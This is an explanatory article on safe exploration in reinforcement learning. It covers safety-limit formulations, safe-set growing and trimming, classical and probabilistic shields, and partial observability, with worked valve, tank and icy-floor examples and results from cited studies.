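# Safe Exploration with Shields and Pre-Screened Action Sets

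## Learning by trial and error under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its choices by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually favours actions that brought more. The learner has to try actions to discover their effects, and some of them cause damage. Deducting reward for harmful actions helps, but as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, it does not guarantee safety, even after the learner has stopped experimenting. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to run the trials with no harm or a bounded amount of it. One family of methods confines the learner to an approved set, meaning the actions it may take at a given moment.

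### Ten valve settings

For example, a controller might run a plant by adjusting a valve with ten settings, from nearly closed (1) to fully open (10). In each round, it picks a setting and measures the plant's output, which varies by chance. Wider settings produce more on average, but the four widest can damage the plant. A crew repairs any damage before the next round.

| Setting | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
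|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output per round | same as the setting number | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Chance of damage per round | 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The controller starts without any of these figures. Its task is a bandit, a learning problem in which each round the learner picks one action and sees a noisy result, but the action does not change the state for the next round. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) treats bandits as the simplest case of a conflict between exploitation (staying with what has worked best so far) and exploration (trying options that might work better).

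The usual measure is regret. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) gives the standard definition, which is the total expected reward from always taking the best action minus the total expected reward of the learner's own choices. The simplest strategy in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to try every action a fixed number of times and then stay with the apparent best. Suppose the controller tries each setting 20 times. One sweep through the ten settings yields 55 units on average, while ten rounds at setting 10 would yield 100, so the 20 sweeps add 900 units of regret. They also cause about 15 rounds with damage, which regret does not count.

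Under a safety limit, the benchmark becomes the best permitted action. If settings 7 to 10 are out of bounds, the benchmark is setting 6, and a round at setting 4 counts as a loss of two units. But a round at setting 10 would wrongly count as a gain of four units, even though it breaks the limit. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) avoids this by defining each round's loss as the larger of the shortfall in reward and the amount by which the action's average risk exceeds the tolerated level, so extra output can't offset excess risk.

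Sample complexity is the number of trials a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. To conclude with 95% confidence that a setting causes damage in fewer than 1% of rounds, the controller needs about 300 rounds at that setting without any damage. If the setting caused damage in exactly 1% of rounds, a run of 300 without damage would occur about 5% of the time. No finite number of rounds without damage can establish that the chance of damage is zero.

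### When the situation changes

In a real plant, earlier actions can change the effect of later ones. Suppose setting 8 is harmless while the tank is cool but destructive once it is hot, and running at setting 8 tends to heat the tank. The controller's problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action taken in a state gives a reward and a probability distribution over next states. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines the learner's goal as finding, among the policies that respect the safety limit, the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards may count for less.

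The approved set now depends on the state. *Guardian* (2025) defines it using a function g(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is permissible in state s and 0 otherwise. The approved set in s contains exactly the actions with g(s, a) = 1, and a valid policy assigns zero probability to all others. Obtaining g is the hard part, because an action can cause no damage itself but still heat the tank to a point where every setting causes damage.

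### Three kinds of safety limit

Screening actions requires a definition of what counts as safe. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven common formulations, which fall roughly into three kinds.

The strictest safety limit requires the probability of harm to be zero. For the valve, this leaves settings 1 to 6 and an output of 6 units per round.

A probability limit caps the probability of harm. With a limit of 2% per round, setting 7 becomes acceptable and output rises to 7. *Safety by Design* (2026) uses this kind of limit. The cost incurred in a round must stay below a threshold with high probability, regardless of the average cost.

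An average-cost budget requires only that cost stays low on average. If each round with damage counts as a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.02 per round, the budget is equivalent to the 2% probability limit for a single setting in a single round. Over many rounds it is looser, because the controller can mix settings. For example, running setting 7 three quarters of the time and setting 8 one quarter gives an average cost of exactly 0.02 and an average output of 7.25, even though the per-round limit excludes setting 8. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with two actions, one harmless with reward ½ and the other certain to do harm with reward 1. Under an aggregate budget, the best plan takes the harmful action in a fixed share of all rounds. In a clinical trial, their motivating example, that plan would harm the same share of patients.

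The period over which a limit applies also matters. Setting 7 has a 1% chance of damage per round, but over 100 rounds the chance of at least one damaging round is 63%. The probability of any harm during an episode can never exceed the expected number of harmful events, so a tight enough limit on that number also limits the probability. A limit on the probability does not keep the expected number equally low. For example, a plant with a 1% chance per episode of a hundred damaging rounds, and otherwise no damage, meets a 1% limit but averages one damaging round per episode. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point for robots, showing that a limit on a suitable measure of expected harm can guarantee the probability limit, but that the two limits are not equivalent.

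A limit on average damage also allows damage to vary widely between episodes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the learner can repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, and then stop. Under a hard cap of 5, the best policy incurs exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 at each step, which causes no damage in one episode out of six and 10 units or more in about 16% of episodes.

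Stricter limits usually reduce reward, according to the 2024 survey, and the valve figures (6, 7 and 7.25) illustrate this. It also distinguishes algorithms that keep the limit during training from those that meet it only once learning has settled. Several of the best-known methods for average-cost budgets are of the second kind. Mestres and colleagues note that these methods generally don't guarantee the limit throughout learning, so a plant could exceed it in the first week. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore impose the limit at every step from the first episode. The cost of the action taken at step h may not exceed a threshold b(h), which can change over time. They prove that three common formulations can be written this way, though expected-cost budgets cannot.

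### Growing the set or trimming it

Suppose that for each setting the controller keeps a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true chance of damage. The range runs from 0 to 1 before any trials and narrows as data come in. The controller can use these ranges to form an approved set in two ways.

Growing admits an action once the upper end of its estimated cost range falls below the limit. In the algorithm that Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues propose, the approved set at each step holds the actions whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is at most b(h). Trimming, which Chen and colleagues use, keeps an action until the lower end of its range rises above the limit. With no data, growing approves no actions, while trimming approves all of them. Growing therefore has to start from something known to be safe. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement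 learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) assume a set of safe starting states, because the learner could not otherwise certify its first move.

Suppose the valve's operator vouches for settings 1 to 3. A sensor measures vibration, damage is possible only above 10 units, and the engineers know that vibration differs by at most 2 units between neighbouring settings. Vibration at setting 3 is 5 units, so it can be at most 7 at setting 4 and 9 at setting 5, and both settings join the approved set. The sensor then measures 8.5 at setting 5. Vibration at setting 6 could therefore reach 10.5, so that setting stays out. Its true vibration is 9.5, which is safe, but the controller cannot learn this by taking more measurements at setting 5. The controller never causes damage, but it forgoes one unit of output per round for as long as it runs.

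How much reward the learner gives up by growing the safe set depends a good deal on the estimator. The error bound of Murali and colleagues contains a term that more data cannot remove, so some safe states may never be certified. Even so, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method on simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, without any violations. The test for adding a state is stricter in an MDP, where *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the learner can reach the state from the current safe set and return, staying safe both ways.

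Trimming has the opposite fault. The controller starts with all ten settings and drops each one the first time it causes damage. Settings 1 to 6 never cause damage, so the controller keeps them all and loses nothing in the long run. But it damages the plant four times first, once for each bad setting. Setting 7 takes the longest to cause damage, an average of 100 rounds of use. The controller spends an average of 127 rounds on unsafe settings before it has removed them all. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, call this count exposure, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm results. They accept that a learner without a model of its environment will cause some harm in training, and try to limit how much. Trimming is probably the better choice if damage means replacing a gasket,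 but it is unacceptable if damage means an explosion.

### Two ways to misjudge an action

Any screening rule that works from noisy data can treat an unsafe action as safe (a false admission) or exclude a safe one (a false rejection).

Under the 2% probability limit, setting 7 (1%) is safe and setting 8 (5%) is not. Suppose the controller tests each setting for 20 rounds. If it admits only settings that cause no damage in the test, it wrongly rejects setting 7 with probability 18% and wrongly admits setting 8 with probability 36%. If it tolerates one damaging round, the false rejection rate drops to 2%, but the false admission rate rises to 74%. With the same amount of data, changing the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. More data can reduce both. With 200 rounds per setting and a tolerance of four damaging rounds, the error rates are about 5% and 3%. But 200 rounds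 at setting 8 damage the plant ten times on average, so the more accurate test causes more of the damage it is meant to prevent.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the same trade-off on a harder task. A planning program steers a simulated ball through a maze with a block in it. A learned filter checks each move using camera images and motion readings, and brakes the ball if it rejects the move. The researchers built three filter designs from the same recorded episodes and varied the share of hazardous moves each could let through. When that limit was 20%, all three designs rejected about 4% of safe moves. At 0.2%, the best design rejected 28% of safe moves and the other two rejected about two thirds.

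The weaker filters' refusals kept the planner from reaching many goals. At a tolerance of 2%, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals with the best filter, the same as with no filter, but only 39% and 32% with the other two. Their decisions barely depended on where the block was. A filter that cannot tell safe situations from dangerous ones can avoid admitting dangerous moves only by refusing safe ones too. These results come from one simulated maze, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere.

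### Knowledge from outside the trials

A learner with no prior knowledge has to enter a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) concludes that no learner can completely avoid harm in high-risk environments without external knowledge. The knowledge used to screen actions comes in four main forms.

One source of safety information is a model. If engineers can write down how valve, pressure and temperature interact, a program can work out in advance which settings are safe in each state, and a shield, a component between learner and environment, can block the rest. A second source is a safe starting set, such as the three settings that the plant has used for years. The controller can also begin with a burn-in phase in which it uses these settings only to gather data. A third is similarity between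 actions, which let the controller judge setting 4 from measurements at setting 3. Without some such regularity, trials of one setting give no information about its neighbours. The last is an adviser, a trusted person or policy to whom the learner can hand over a decision. García and Fernández think initial knowledge alone is not enough, because later exploration takes the learner into states that this knowledge did not cover, and they see a teacher's advice as the way to handle those states.

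Many methods need several of these assumptions. The algorithm of Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues requires an emergency stop that always returns the system to its starting state, a best policy that keeps some distance from the limit, and a reliable measure of uncertainty about cost. The guarantees hold only as far as such assumptions do. For example, if a valve resonates at one setting, vibration there might jump by 6 units when the engineers allowed for a jump of only 2, and the controller would still certify that setting as safe.

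## Shields computed from a known model

If engineers already know how an environment can behave, a shield can block unsafe actions from the first trial onward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classical version of this method, which uses a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment to compute the approved set for every state before learning starts. The method uses no trial data, so sampling error cannot cause a false admission, but mistakes can still come from the rule, the model or a misreading of the current state.

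### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

The paper's running example is a valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each new position for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save heating energy, but has to discover how energy use depends on the water level.

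Engineers first write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. G(level < 100) rules out an overflow. The part of the rule about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. Any violation of a safety rule shows up after a finite number of steps. "The valve opens eventually" is not a safety rule in this sense, because no finite record is enough to prove that it never will.

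A standard procedure translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton for the tank needs six states to record the valve's position and how recently it changed, plus an error state for violations.

The engineers also supply an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. For the tank, it divides the water level into one-litre bands and lists which bands can follow each band when the valve is open and when it is closed, without giving probabilities. It may include changes that never occur in the real tank, but it must include every change that can occur.

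A program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each turn, the environment can make any move the abstraction permits, and the learner picks an action. The learner loses if the automaton reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case. The tank's game has 602 states, one for each combination of six automaton states and a hundred water levels, plus two end states.

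A state is winning if the learner can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. To find the winning states, the program works backwards from the error state. It marks that state, then marks every state where each of the learner's actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states are winning. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is winning.

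For the tank, the calculation yields two limits that the rule does not state. The learner may not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and any level above 99 is a violation in the automaton. It may not close the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again.

### Six cells and a shaft

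A smaller example can be solved by hand. A robot moves one cell per step on this floor:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F (open shaft) |

The top row is dry. The bottom row is icy, so whatever move the robot tries in D or E, it may slide one cell to the right instead. The safety rule is never to enter F.

| Cell | Where each move can end | Marked as dangerous | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
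| A | right: B; down: D | no | right |
| B | left: A; right: C; down: E | no | left, right |
| C | left: B; down: F | no | left |
| D | up: A or E; right: E | in round 2 | none |
| E | up: B or F; left: D or F; right: F | in round 1 | none |

The program begins by marking F. In round 1 it marks E, because every move from E can end in the shaft. In round 2 it marks D, because every move from D can end in E. In round 3 it marks nothing, because A, B and C each have a move that stays in the top row. These three cells are the winning states.

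Moving down from A takes the robot undamaged to D, two cells from the shaft, but from there no choice of moves can rule out a fall. The shield therefore blocks the move, which a check of only the next step would allow.

### Safety and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shield. The first is safety, which follows by induction. The learner starts in a winning state, and every allowed action leads to another winning state. Every winning state also has at least one allowed action, so the learner never gets stuck. It therefore never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among allowed actions, so it holds even if the learner picks them at random.

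Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation. For any blocked action, the proof constructs an environment that fits the abstraction but makes the action dangerous, with all the outcomes that the abstraction permits equally likely. On the six-cell floor, the robot would then slide half the time in D and E. After moving down from A, it would fall with at least 25% probability, even if it always tried to drive back up. The robot could not tell this floor from a harmless one by anything it observed in the top row. Any shield that allowed the move would therefore be unsafe on some floor that matches the model.

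This second guarantee is relative to the abstraction. If D is actually dry, blocking the way down from A is a false rejection, and only a more accurate abstraction would remove it. The shield also ignores how likely a slide is. With a 10% chance of sliding, a robot that moved down from A and then drove straight back up would fall only 1% of the time, but the shield still blocks the move down, so a robot whose parcel lies in D could never fetch it. If ice covered the whole floor and could carry the robot towards the shaft from every cell, there would be no winning state and no shield. Shields with a risk threshold can handle such cases.

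### Offering a list or correcting a choice

The same calculation can serve two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the learner the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely, then replaces the action if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the learner always receives the result of the action it picked, but the learning algorithm has to accept a changing list of actions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, several popular algorithms have versions that do, and others can be hard to adapt. The learner also has to use the list in its calculations. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, should consider only the allowed actions when it estimates the next state's value. Otherwise, a state could look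 attractive because of an action that the shield will never permit.

A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. It needs a rule for choosing a replacement when the proposed action is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several options, including a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the learner currently values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If all the ranked actions are unsafe, the shield picks an action from outside the ranking.

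Both kinds of shield preserve convergence. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges here. A post-shield must pick replacement actions in a way that does not change over time. The learner may also need to see the shield's internal state. In the tank example, that state records how long the valve has been in its current position, which the learner cannot tell from the water level alone.

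### The reward for a replaced action

Suppose the robot is in B and chooses to move down. A post-shield sends it right instead, to C, where it earns a reward of 1. The learner must then assign credit for that reward. If it credits "down", it may come to prefer a move that would be dangerous without the shield. If it credits only "right", it learns the correct result of moving right but learns nothing about "down", and may keep proposing it.

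Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action with the reward it earned. They consider giving the rejected action either a negative reward or the same reward as the executed one. With the same reward, unsafe actions can become part of the learner's best policy, which does no harm as long as the shield replaces them with safe ones. A negative reward discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the learner stops proposing them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training with either option.

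Krasowski and colleagues compared four schemes, shown here for the robot in B with a penalty of 2 for unsafe proposals:

| Scheme | Value recorded for "down" | Value recorded for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, no penalty | 1 | nothing |
| Chosen action with penalty | −1 | nothing |
| Executed action only | nothing | 1 |
| Both actions | −1 | 1 |

One study trained five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor drone. The penalty scheme earned the most reward and needed the fewest corrections. When the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, both schemes that credited the executed action reduced performance. One possible reason is that some algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn from actions drawn from their own current policy. Crediting a replacement action breaks that assumption because the action comes from the shield.

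These findings are in tension with the recommendation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to tie the reward to the executed action. They also differ from the result of one of the original experiments, in which penalties led a robot in a grid world with a moving opponent to take a suboptimal route. Only a robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best route. The best scheme probably depends on the task and the algorithm. A penalty at least discourages the learner from proposing unsafe actions, which matters if anyone plans to remove the shield later.

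### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated domains. In one, a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In another, a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid walls and an opponent circling the centre. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Over 100 episodes, only unshielded robots received negative total rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

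In the second domain, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block. Its shield used only information about which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended after about 150 episodes.

The third domain was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had enough oxygen but no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and left the score roughly unchanged. In the water tank, controllers found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but needed far fewer episodes with one.

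The experiments showed that the method could work alongside both simple learners and neural networks. However, the experiments were small, and the shields for the two grid worlds came from exact models of the environment, so the results provide little evidence about how well shields work when the model is inaccurate.

### Wrong models, missing hazards and large state spaces

Suppose the ice on the six-cell floor has spread to B, so that a robot driving right from there can slide down into E. The abstraction still lists B as dry, so the shield allows the move. The guarantee covers only environments that behave as the abstraction permits, and it no longer applies once the robot is in E. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any event that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the learner, and the shield allows every action from then on.

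One safeguard against an inaccurate model is to check it during operation. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares observed transitions with the model. A later version starts with several candidate models and is provably safe as long as one of them is correct throughout. But a monitor can detect a transition the model didn't predict only after it has happened, which may be too late.

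Even with a correct model, a shield doesn't protect against a hazard that its rule omits. A rule about the shaft, for example, doesn't protect a person crossing cell B. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system classifies an object correctly.

Computation also limits these shields. The time needed to find the winning states is proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows very quickly as features are added. Ten features with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Engineers can reduce this number by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the robot's destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the most advanced methods handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The shielding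 software that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 stores each state individually, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. They also consider building the model a major obstacle, because it takes expertise that few reinforcement learning practitioners have. Their software generates the model automatically, but only for a family of grid worlds.

### When the state is hidden

So far the shield has received the exact current state, but often the learner observes only part of it or observes it through an unreliable sensor. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each state produces an observation and several states can produce the same one.

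*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combines shields for POMDPs with deep learning algorithms. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the system could be in given the actions and observations so far. After each action, it updates this set to the states that could follow from the current ones and that fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could result is winning.

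Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states with nonzero probability. The model therefore needs only a list of possible transitions. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the list may contain extra transitions but must not omit any. If the system must also reach a goal with certainty, the list must be exact.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated tasks, such as driving a rover with limited fuel and evading a faster robot with a limited field of view. They ran five learning algorithms and counted violations in detail for one of them, REINFORCE. Each run had 5,000 training episodes, with at most one violation per episode. In some runs they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually, by lowering the probability of applying it.

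| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks. Removing the shield gradually worked much better than removing it suddenly, probably because the learner received negative rewards for unsafe actions while the shield still caught most of them. Giving the learner the belief support without the shield helped it learn but did not make it safe. In the evasion task, the shield made little difference to reward because the collisions it prevented were very unlikely even without it.

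Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each part also includes the cells just across its border, so that its shield can check whether a move out of the quadrant is safe. The program computes a shield for each part, and the learner may take only actions that all the shields allow.

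Dividing the shield cut the computing time on a 16-by-16 grid with traps from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. On a 20-by-20 grid, the divided shield took 1,605 seconds, while the single shield was unfinished after 100,000. The paper reports a gain in scale of two orders of magnitude, but where it gives full state counts, the largest models solved with divided shields have only about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest solved with a single shield. The true gain may be greater, since the divided method finished every case. The divided method also caused no violations, although 75% of its training runs succeeded, compared with 90% under a single shield on the smaller tasks. The researchers chose the divisions by hand.

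Noisy perception is a harder problem. Suppose the water tank's valve is closed and its gauge is so unreliable that the level could be just above 1 litre or about 95 litres. Keeping the valve closed could run the tank dry, and opening it could make the tank overflow. No action is safe in both cases, so a shield based on belief supports cannot allow any action, even if one of the levels is extremely unlikely.

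*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports this problem in tests of the 2023 shield on four tasks. In one, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. This task had no winning belief support, so the shield blocked almost every run from the start. On a trap-filled grid with 50 states and only three observations, 98–99% of runs got stuck. On a fuel task with 344 states, the shield was too large to compute. The shield worked well only on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where a single observation almost identifies the state. Scarbro and Mangal had changed the observations in the grid and fuel tasks, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones.

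The alternative method estimates the rates of perception errors from data and accounts for the probability of each state. At its most cautious setting in the taxiing task, 25.5% of runs still ended in failure and 21.5% got stuck. On the grid, failures fell to 6%, but 80% of runs got stuck. The method was too slow for the fuel and pole-balancing tasks.

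## Shields that accept a small probability of harm

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to harm later, however unlikely that harm is, so it may leave the learner with almost no actions to choose from. A probabilistic shield limits the probability of harm, for example to a 5% chance per episode that the robot on the six-cell floor falls into the shaft. This limit is much harder to enforce than a ban, because the risk of one step depends on what the learner does in all the others.

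### The lowest achievable risk

A probabilistic shield needs a model that gives the probability of each transition, where a classical shield needs only a list of possible ones. For each state s, let V(s) be the minimal probability of ever reaching a bad state, assuming that the learner makes the safest choice at every step. V is 1 in a bad state. Elsewhere,

V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

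where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Value iteration finds V by starting with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then applying the formula again and again. On the six-cell floor with a 10% chance of sliding, the first round gives E a value of 0.1, because a robot driving up from E slides into the shaft one time in ten. The second round gives D a value of 0.01, because a robot driving up from D falls only if it slides twice. A, B and C stay at 0.

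Stopping value iteration too early would understate the danger, since D still has a value of 0 after the first round. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses variants of value iteration that give an upper bound on V.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

The first widely used probabilistic shield came from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They define the risk of an action, r(s, a), as the probability of harm if the learner takes a now and makes the safest choices from then on. Their delta-shield allows a in s if

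δ · r(s, a) ≤ V(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one:

| Cell | Move | Risk | With δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0 | allowed |
| A | down | 0.01 | blocked |
| D | up | 0.01 | allowed |
| D | right | 0.1 | blocked |
| E | up | 0.1 | allowed |
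| E | left | 0.109 | allowed |
| E | right | 1 | blocked |

The safest action always passes, so the learner never gets stuck, even on a floor with ice everywhere. But in A, the safest move carries no risk, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the shield blocks the move down for any δ above 0, as a classical shield would. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) also tested an additive version, which compares the difference between the two risks with a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.01, the robot could drive down to D.

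Jansen and colleagues tested the delta-shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the learner collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observed games and left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The shield looked only ten steps ahead because, over a long enough period, the probability of being caught is often 1 and errors in the model build up.

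Shielding raised the share of training games that the learner won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% with three ghosts. With four ghosts in a large maze, the learner won no games with or without the shield, although shielding improved its average score from −129 to 340. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the learner. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a fork-lift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Despite these large improvements, the remaining failures show that a delta-shield does not keep the learner's failure rate below any particular limit.

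### How small risks add up

Suppose the limit on the icy floor is 5% per episode, and an additive shield with a margin of 0.01 lets the robot drive down to D. A trip down and straight back up carries a 1% risk, and the shield allows every later trip under the same margin. Five trips carry a total risk of 4.9%, six carry 5.9% and fifty carry 39%.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps, which we can picture as a robot crossing three roads. Driving straight across a road causes a collision with probability 10%. The first two roads also have a bridge, which is safe, but the third does not. The limit on the probability of a collision is 20%.

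| First road | Second road | Third road | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | bridge | drive across | 10% |
| drive across | bridge | drive across | 19% |
| bridge | drive across | drive across | 19% |
| drive across | drive across | drive across | 27.1% |

At each of the first two roads, driving across carries a 19% risk if the robot takes the safest option afterwards, compared with 10% for the bridge. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the robot to drive across both roads, which raises the total risk to 27.1% and exceeds the limit. Whether the robot can drive across the second road and stay within the limit depends on what it did at the first, but a delta-shield uses only the current state.

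Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They mention a stricter rule that rates each action by the probability of harm if the learner makes the worst choices afterwards. At the first road, this rule would block driving across (27.1%) and allow the bridge (19%), which keeps the robot within the limit. On the icy floor, a robot that makes the worst choices can reach the shaft from any cell, so the rule would block every move.

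### Why no shield can have both guarantees

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues never lets the learner break the rule, and never interferes with a learner that would have kept it anyway. Heck and colleagues ask whether a probabilistic shield can do the same. It would need two properties:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the learner follows, the probability of harm with the shield stays within the limit.
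- Strong permissiveness: if a policy already meets the limit, the shield leaves all its choices unchanged.

For every limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there is provably an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both properties. In the example for a 50% limit, a robot enters a left or a right room with equal probability. In each room it can take a harmless action or one that is certain to cause damage.

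| Policy | Left room | Right room | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | harmless | 0% |
| 2 | harmful | harmless | 50% |
| 3 | harmless | harmful | 50% |
| 4 | harmful | harmful | 100% |

Policy 4 breaks the limit, so a safe shield must change that policy's choice in at least one room. If it changes the choice in the left room, it must also change policy 2's choice there, because a robot following policy 2 arrives with the same history and proposes the same action. But policy 2 meets the limit, so the shield has interfered with a safe policy. If the shield changes the choice in the right room instead, the same argument applies to policy 3.

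The shield receives information about only one path through the environment, but the probability of harm also depends on what the policy would have done on all the others. More memory, more computing power or a better model would therefore not help. If the limit is zero, the conflict disappears, because a harmful action in one room breaks the rule whatever happens in the other.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

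A shield can still have one of the two strong properties and a weaker form of the other. Heck and colleagues construct two such shields, which make different assumptions about the paths the learner did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the learner would have made the safest choices on every other path. At each step, it takes the difference between the risk of the chosen action and V(s), multiplies it by the probability of getting that far, and adds the result to a running total. It allows a choice as long as the total stays at or below the limit minus V at the start. On the three roads, the total can be at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Driving across the first road adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. Driving across the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield sends the robot over the bridge.

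The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices on every other path. It tracks incurred safety, the total amount by which the learner's choices have been safer than the worst ones available, and allows risky choices only once this total is large enough. The worst policy on the roads has a risk of 0.271, so the robot must first reduce the worst-case risk by 0.071 to meet the limit of 0.2. Taking the first bridge reduces it by 0.081, to 0.19, and the robot may then drive across the second road. But the shield never allows the robot to drive across the first road and then take the second bridge, although that plan is equally safe.

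Both shields can also apply to a random choice. If the robot tosses a coin at the first road, its risk is 0.045, which the optimistic shield accepts. The coin toss saves only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield sends the robot over the bridge.

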